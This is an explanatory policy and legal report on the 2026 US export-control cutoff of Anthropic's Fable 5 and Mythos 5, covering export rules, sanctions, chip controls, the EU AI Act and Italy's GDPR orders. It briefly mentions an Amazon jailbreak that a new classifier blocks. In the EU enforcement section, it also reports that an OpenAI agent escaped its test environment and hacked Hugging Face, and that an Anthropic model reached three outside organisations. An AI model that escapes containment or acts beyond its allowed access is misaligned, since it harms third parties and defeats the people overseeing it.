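Sources disagree about whether Fable 5 returned on 30 June or 1 July because the licence requirement ended on 30 June and the service resumed the next day. Rasser (2026) gives 30 June for the public return in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Anthropic promised access "starting tomorrow" in its announcement that day, and Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access was restored on 1 July.

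| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Still withdrawn, and still under the licence requirement | No licence needed for organisations on a government list and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted, service still off | Licence requirement lifted; in service for a set of US organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own service, and working on Bedrock for at least some customers | Anthropic announces that access is restored, without specifying which foreign partners have it |

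The letter of 26 June avoided the problem of nationality by approving organisations, so a listed company could give Mythos 5 to its foreign staff without anybody checking their nationality. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, and the partial release was for American organisations, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

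The second letter, on 30 June, came with conditions. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Axios (2026), in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, could not establish what, if anything, Anthropic had changed about foreign nationals' access, which the original order had restricted.

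Access to Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock returned quickly. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the news at 8:31 pm Eastern on 30 June. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a tester got an answer from the model through Bedrock's US route just over six hours later, at 15:50 Japan time on 1 July. The outage on that route had lasted a little over 18 days. The speed of the return suggests that AWS had kept the weights or received them in advance. In the terms used earlier, Washington had caused an access cutoff, not a complete stop.

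European customers may have waited longer. AWS's documentation now lists the global route as the only way to reach Fable 5 from Frankfurt, and Classmethod's tester could not get that route to work from Virginia or Tokyo. The tester could not tell whether the service or the account's settings caused the failure. Stockholm had also dropped off the list of regions offering the model, and Ireland had joined it.

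### Access for trusted partners abroad

Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 still needed Washington's goodwill after the controls were lifted. On 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its international Glasswing partners, but it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" about readmitting them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set out a similar arrangement for future models, in which developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

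Such an arrangement existed informally before the shutdown. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, the Washington Post reported. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that some weeks before the June order, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. In that case, the government ended a foreign customer's access by request, without a licence requirement or public notice.

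Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, wants Congress to replace these dealings with a review agency bound by statute. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim about a model and could choose a proportionate remedy, such as a patch or narrower access, before a full shutdown. Allied countries would recognise each other's security evaluations. The plan would have given Anthropic and its customers a clearer process in June, and perhaps a much smaller interruption. It would do less for a company in the South Korean firm's position, because officials would still have to decide which foreign companies they trust with a model, even after an evaluation had established how safe it is. Rasser treats common export controls among allies as a long-term goal.

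## Can the developer's home government lawfully cut off a model abroad?

The US government can lawfully forbid American companies to serve particular people, organisations and countries abroad. It is much less certain that it could lawfully bar every foreigner from two models, as it did in June 2026. Congress wrote the export laws mainly for things that cross a border or that somebody hands over, but a person who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers.

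### How the export rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations apply to nearly every American product, but most products can go to most countries without a licence. BIS requires licences for items on a public control list, and it can add requirements for a particular buyer, country or use.

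In these rules, "technology" means only information needed to develop, produce or use an item that the rules cover, such as the process instructions for a chip factory. Sending technology or software out of the United States is an export, whether on a disk or as a download.

A release occurs when a person sees or receives enough to learn the technology. In 2016 BIS explained that neither "merely seeing an item briefly" nor potential access is necessarily a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A release to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a French engineer with a green card can work on controlled technology in Chicago without a licence.

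An "is informed" letter is the fastest way to impose a new licence requirement. BIS writes to one company and describes a kind of export, and the company then needs a licence for it. The company can apply for one but must stop the exports until BIS grants it. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments, and it normally keeps the letter secret. A company that ignores the letter risks fines, and its executives can face up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. These penalties help to explain why Anthropic complied within hours.

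BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The June letter was far broader. It was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

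### Weights, answers and access

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that an export control on a model might cover, which the law treats differently: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any use of the running model.

| What the foreign person gets | Is it an export or deemed export? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Probably |
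| An answer that contains controlled technical information | Arguably |
| An ordinary answer, such as a discharge letter | Hardly, since it contains no controlled technology |
| Use of a model whose weights stay on the provider's server | No, under the position BIS took for years; the June letter depends on a different view |

Weights fit export rules best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added some weights to the control list, requiring a licence to export those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS was therefore not enforcing any listed control on Fable 5's weights in June, and Commerce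 Secretary Howard Lutnick needed another legal basis. BIS formally deleted the entry for weights in November 2026.

Rozenshtein argues that a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, because the weights of a model served over the internet never leave Anthropic's servers. This is true of Anthropic's own service, but AWS needed a copy of the weights in Stockholm to serve Fable 5 from there. A control on weights could have stopped AWS from sending further copies to Sweden, but it might not have stopped AWS from running a copy it had already lawfully exported, since running a model on the same machines is neither an export nor a transfer.

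A control on weights would also affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers who could have fixed the jailbreak. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70% of technical staff at leading US labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the labs' engineers. That probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover.

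Answers are harder to classify. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled cyberweapon, the answer itself might be "technology", as Rozenshtein suggests, and the user has clearly received it. A control on this basis would have to be limited to particular kinds of answer. It could require Anthropic to keep its classifiers working well, but it would give BIS no reason to stop a doctor in Frankfurt from using the model to draft letters.

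The June letter cut off remote use, and here the government's main problem is BIS's own past opinions. BIS advised in 2009 that renting out cloud computing power is not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also found no export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer of Fable 5 is in much the same position as a user of that software.

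### The legal basis of the June letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick had cited two provisions, and neither easily supports a worldwide ban.

The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, restricts exports for military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can send an "is informed" letter under it when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for that purpose. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. The government could point to its reported suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos, which might justify cutting off one or more companies but are a weak reason for barring a hospital in Sweden or Anthropic's own Canadian engineers.

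A narrower order could have avoided part of this dispute. A separate BIS rule restricts Americans from supporting military intelligence in the same countries, even when they export nothing.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. One of its examples of such a control helps the government: informing a person that a licence is required. But the provision applies to technology that the government has identified through the section's own process, which includes public comment. If officials skipped that process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the provision gives them little support.

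Both provisions also depend on an export or a similar transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that giving someone access to Fable 5 does not release it, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that foreign companies can learn from the model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this, so the government could cite those complaints against the company.

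The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people generally can't. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a controlled release just because someone could distill the model.

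This is a good argument for the French engineer in Chicago, but it is weaker for a customer in Lyon, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports, and a company that sends object code to France has exported it. The customer in Lyon has to rely instead on BIS's opinions about remote access, which are favourable but could change. The distillation argument can't justify so broad an order. A laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen questions may well extract something valuable, but a doctor who asks for ten letters a day does not.

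On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework for the government's authority was facially plausible, but that it was "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. On this account, the government would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that if Anthropic's filters did not work, any foreign user might obtain a dangerous answer that the export rules do cover. The case would then depend on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

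The Harvard Law Review essay also addresses this theory, noting that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. An answer the model has not yet written also looks like potential access, which BIS had said was not a release. The essay's argument is stronger on the published text. Judges tend to trust officials about whether a security threat exists, but that helps the government less when the dispute is about what "export" means.

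### A lawsuit and an unfinished bill

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform". It argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by both the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute.

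Legion faces several obstacles unrelated to whether access is an export. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, so the government can blame Legion's loss of access on Anthropic's decision to disable the models for everyone. Congress also exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency's decisions. Legion can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

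Lutnick lifted the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, which lets the government argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. No court has issued a reported ruling, and the government could use the same legal theory again.

A bill in Congress would settle much of the argument about remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it already can for exports. The government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes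 Remote Access Security Act*.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. McCormick's office said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". This weakens the government's case, because lawmakers who thought BIS already had the power would have had little reason to vote for the bill. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to remove a doubt, and the sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips.

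The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and no Senate vote has been reported. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if the bill passed, BIS would have to place a model under export controls before it could restrict access to it, and in November BIS deleted the control list entry that would have made this easiest.

### Sanctions

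Sanctions are a more secure way to cut off a particular customer. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings with named people, companies or governments. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the lists. American companies generally have to stop serving anyone on the main list. This is how US sanctions came to threaten the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. The rules also cover any company at least half owned by listed people, so a German hospital could lose its model because of its owner.

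OFAC doesn't need to show that anything was exported, because sanctions cover services and other transactions. Its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. If the US government wanted to cut off one foreign ministry or company from every American model, sanctions would give it a much stronger legal basis than the theory behind the June letter.

IEEPA's Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), bars the president from using the Act to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. The export statute has no such limit. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Legion makes a similar argument about Fable 5, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the model and its answers arguably qualify as informational materials.

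The exemption may not help a hospital much, though. OFAC has traditionally applied it only to materials that already exist, and a model writes a discharge letter only after a doctor asks for it. The weights exist beforehand, but customers never receive them. A court could reject OFAC's reading or decide that a model is closer to a publisher than to a consultant who writes to order. Until one does, an American company is unlikely to rely on the exemption to serve a sanctioned customer.

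Sanctions would not have been a simple substitute for the June letter. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, OFAC has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The essay also finds that a 2019 executive order on information technology, issued under IEEPA, fits poorly because it targets imports from foreign adversaries.

### Control through chips

The United States can also affect models that no American company built, because many of them run on American chips. US export rules still apply to advanced American chips after they leave the country, and they also cover many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to receive these chips, even at a subsidiary in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in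 force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Chinese companies could still rent the chips. A data centre in Malaysia could buy them and lease the computing power to a Chinese developer, which BIS's 2009 opinion treated as a service outside the rules. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts much of this leasing. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

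Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is a small cluster for companies that train leading models, and answering a popular model's users could take more chips than that.

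The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's computing work across several connected sites. It also applies if the operator changes the chips' intended use after buying them. Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

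BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule's design also bears on the June letter, because the government could have declared remote access to American technology an export but instead attached conditions to the chips. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without overturning it.

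Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model in China, owns the weights, and serves the model to customers across Asia on 2,000 H100s rented from a Malaysian company in Johor. BIS could not treat that model as American technology merely because it runs on Nvidia chips, so a letter like the one Anthropic received would have little legal basis.

The chips, however, together score about 31.6 million, more than two and a half times the threshold. If the Malaysian company was providing this service before the rule appeared, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If it bought the chips for a local bank and now wants to give them to the Chinese developer, it needs a licence for the change of use. Its suppliers will also need a licence for any new chips they know are for this purpose.

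BIS can refuse licences, impose penalties and stop the data-centre company from buying more American chips, but it can't switch off the machines in Johor. The threat of losing access to those chips may be enough to make the data-centre company end the contract. Customers would then lose the model without any order to its developer. The Hangzhou company would still have the weights and could move them to Chinese chips or to a data centre below the threshold, if it could find enough capacity.

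The result might be different if the model had open weights and the Malaysian company ran it for its own customers. The company would then be using the chips itself, and the Chinese developer would not be its customer. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" Chinese-headquartered companies, so paying the developer a share of the revenue could lead to a dispute over whether the computing was provided "for" the developer.

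Companies may challenge parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", and operators can reasonably say they relied on BIS's published opinions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Review before release

The government can also influence foreign access before a model is released, through the voluntary review in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the review concerns cybersecurity and that its framework was due by 1 August. The order expressly states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

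In a formal licensing system, a developer may not release a model until an official approves it, and the law usually provides criteria and a way to appeal. The June order has no such prohibition, so a developer can legally refuse the review. But ten days after the president signed it, the government imposed a licence requirement on a model Anthropic had already released, and did so in a single evening. When the government lifted the requirement, Anthropic made promises that also covered future models. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

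That title is a fair description, at least for the companies with the strongest models. They can decline the review, but they risk an export letter if officials object to what they release. The arrangement also lacks protections that a licensing statute would probably contain. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model needs to pass. Foreign customers have particular reason to worry, because export controls are aimed at them and a developer can avoid trouble by releasing a model to Americans first.

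### What Beijing can order

Chinese law gives the government comparable powers over Chinese developers, and officials there have less reason to fear the courts. Every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can fine or suspend providers. Graylin and Rosenwasser counted more than 700 models registered by the end of 2025. These rules generally don't cover a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

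For foreign customers, China's Export Control Law of 2020 matters more. It covers technology and related data, including what Chinese companies provide to foreigners, and it lets the government impose temporary controls of up to two years on items not on its control list. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing for a sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to a separate list of restricted technologies, which gave it a possible veto over the deal.

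Officials can also use informal pressure. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chip after Washington approved limited sales, and that the state holds special shares in leading AI companies. A Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse a quiet request to stop serving a foreign customer.

The Chinese government has less control over models whose weights are already public. Singapore's national model and one published by the city of Rio de Janeiro both build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The government could order Alibaba to close its online service or withhold the next version, but Singapore and Rio could keep running the copies they have.

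## What can the countries where the servers and the users are order?

A host country can stop a model running in its territory by sending police into the data centre or ordering the grid company to cut the power. A country that has users but no servers has to target the sale of the model instead. It can forbid the developer to serve local customers, fine the developer's local branch and tell internet providers to block the service. Both countries can stop a model much more easily than they can keep one available, though the German hospital would usually want them to keep it available.

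### Power over the machines

In September 2019, hundreds of German police officers raided a data centre in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach, where a company rented servers to darknet markets, and seized about 200 machines. Any site that ran only on those machines went down for users everywhere.

The police had investigated serious crimes for years before the raid, and a host country that respects its own courts needs similar grounds to seize anything. Regulators have milder powers over planning, fire safety, electricity and data protection, but these cover buildings or companies and rarely a particular model. If German officials closed AWS's data centres in Frankfurt, they would cut off banks and shops as well as Claude. The closure might not stop the discharge letters for long, because the hospital could probably send its requests to AWS in Stockholm or Paris.

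A narrower order needs someone who can carry it out. German law binds AWS's employees in Frankfurt, but a technician who replaces broken machines may have no access to the software that decides which models Bedrock offers. In practice, officials would address the order to AWS's German company and rely on the threat of fines.

Host countries can also try to keep a foreign-owned business running. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner would move technology and production abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and the Dutch minister suspended the veto order in November.

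Sweden might have tried something similar in June 2026 by forbidding AWS's Swedish company to withdraw Fable 5 from the Stockholm region. But AWS could still have revoked access by software from the United States. Sweden would then have had the chips, and perhaps a copy of the weights that its engineers couldn't decrypt.

### Whom the EU AI Act covers

According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of *Article 2*, the EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. The Act calls the company the "provider", which in the hospital's case is Anthropic.

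Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a model there. Under Article 54, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the representative must check that the developer has drawn up the required documents and must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, can write to the representative instead of the developer. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free, open-source models with public weights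 don't need a representative unless the models pose systemic risks.

The representative gives EU regulators someone to contact in Europe, but little control over the service. It may be a law firm or a compliance company, and it has neither the model's weights nor the means to shut the service down.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The mildest power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a page in its online guide to the Act, the Commission can demand the documents a developer must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

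If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In both cases it has to consult the board of member states first. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) and access to source code.

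In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added more detailed rules. Under these rules, evaluators may get the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer disable logs of what the evaluators do. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

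On paper this is deeper access than most customers or cloud operators could expect. It would be harder to use on the hospital's own service, because the duty to give access falls on the provider, and Anthropic can't enter the AWS accounts that run Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic could offer the Commission the same model on its own machines, but those might have different filters and settings. The US government could also obstruct access. While the June letter was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let European officials use Fable 5 at all.

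Article 93 contains the power to remove a model. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the developer's general duties, such as documentation and the appointment of a representative;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
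- restriction of the model's availability on the market, withdrawal or recall.

Only the second of these expressly requires an evaluation first. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The US government kept more freedom to reverse its decision when it accepted Anthropic's promises in June.

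The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models, but not for the models themselves. Withdrawing a system prevents further supply. Recall also covers copies that customers already have, and includes disabling them. The two have nearly the same effect on a model that customers use over the internet, because each answer is a new act of supply. The difference would matter for a model installed on a customer's own computers, such as a hospital's.

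Although Article 93 calls the measure a "request", a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can't revoke an access key or unload the weights. If Anthropic refused a recall, the model would stay on Bedrock until AWS removed it or another authority found a way to order AWS to do so.

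The Commission can act faster in an emergency. The July regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. Such an order would give the developer a finding to dispute, which the June letter did not, but a hospital might lose the model just as suddenly.

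### What the Commission has done so far

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The delay does not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Those powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

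The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a shift from a very cooperative style of supervision. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so it saw the change directly, but it also earns money when developers worry about it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

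Two incidents made the requests more pressing. During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. When asked about such incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

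Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. Among other things, the AI Office asked whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The European Commission also convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

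A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). No use of Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is publicly known.

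The case may fail on a question of scope, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act therefore doesn't cover the two incidents. The exclusion doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product, so it doesn't fit an escape well, even one in which a model breaks into real companies. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale in the EU, or if the Commission could show that the developer had assessed the risks badly. People familiar with the matter suggested the second argument to Bloomberg.

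A developer can keep its strongest model for its own staff in California and never sell it in Europe. The European Commission then has no sale to forbid, even if the model harms a company in Lyon.

Staffing is another constraint. The EU presented an enforcement team of 38 people on 31 July, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Agence Europe had earlier reported that the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to a report cited by Lawfare. A team of 38 can read documents and ask difficult questions, but it is much more doubtful that it could evaluate several frontier models a month, each with new weights and filters.

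### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

National regulators have already restricted two well-known AI services under the GDPR. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted both times.

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU then, but it had a representative there and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy within about a day. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The Garante later fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

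DeepSeek reacted differently when the Garante asked it on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and where it stored them. The Chinese developer replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and it is unclear who had removed it.

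| | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | ChatGPT for users in Italy, for about four weeks | New downloads of the app from the Italian stores |
| What kept running | ChatGPT in other countries; in Italy, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model | The website, apps that people had already installed, downloaded weights and copies run by other companies |
| Developer's response | Blocked Italian users, then made changes | Denied that EU law applied |

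Some Italians still used ChatGPT even though OpenAI cooperated. Users can get round a block based on internet addresses with a VPN, which sends their traffic through another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Searches for VPNs and similar tools rose at the same time. Such a block probably works better on institutions than on individuals, because a hospital, for example, could hardly tell its doctors to get round an official order.

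The DeepSeek order had almost no effect on the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Microsoft and AWS added R1 to their clouds at the end of that month. An Italian company could run it in Milan without sending any data to China.

The Garante was worried about personal data going to two Chinese companies, and a copy in Milan doesn't send them any, so those copies shouldn't count as a failure of the order. The website is a better test, and it remained reachable from Italy after the order. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough about false answers, which suggests that Italians were still using it.

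Other countries pressured the app stores or negotiated. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025. South Korea had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and restored them in April after changing its privacy terms, though people who already had the app could use it throughout.

The Garante might also find it harder to act alone against OpenAI today, because OpenAI has since set up an Irish company to serve European users. This generally makes Ireland's authority the lead regulator under the GDPR. Other national authorities can still impose urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months. Opening an office in Europe exposes more of a developer's assets to fines, but it also gives the developer some choice over which regulator it deals with first.

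### Can a user country stop a model abroad?

A country where people use a model can usually stop only its use within that country. Germany could forbid Anthropic from serving German customers, but it has no obvious legal basis for stopping the company's servers in Virginia from answering Americans. The EU's AI Act has a similar limit, because Article 93 covers restricting a model on the EU market or withdrawing it from that market.

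European courts have not ruled out worldwide orders. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not require Google to remove search links worldwide when someone in Europe invoked the right to be forgotten, but it let national authorities order this after weighing the rights involved. About a week later it held that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide, within the limits of international law. A court might extend this reasoning to an AI model that keeps repeating a libel. An order to shut down a whole model for users in Brazil because of a risk in Europe would go much further than these rulings.

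An EU order to withdraw a model would also be easier to confine geographically than the US order of June 2026. It would depend mainly on where the developer supplies the model, not on users' nationality, and OpenAI's block in Italy shows that a company can roughly enforce a limit based on location. On Bedrock, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to block EU customers on every route, including those that run requests in the United States. An American hospital could keep using the model, and perhaps a Brazilian hospital whose requests ran in Stockholm could too.

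Safety measures can affect users in more countries than bans do. Suppose the European Commission asked Anthropic to make a model less willing to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic could apply a filter only to European customers. If it retrained the model instead, it would probably use the new weights everywhere, including for American users, to avoid the cost of serving two versions.

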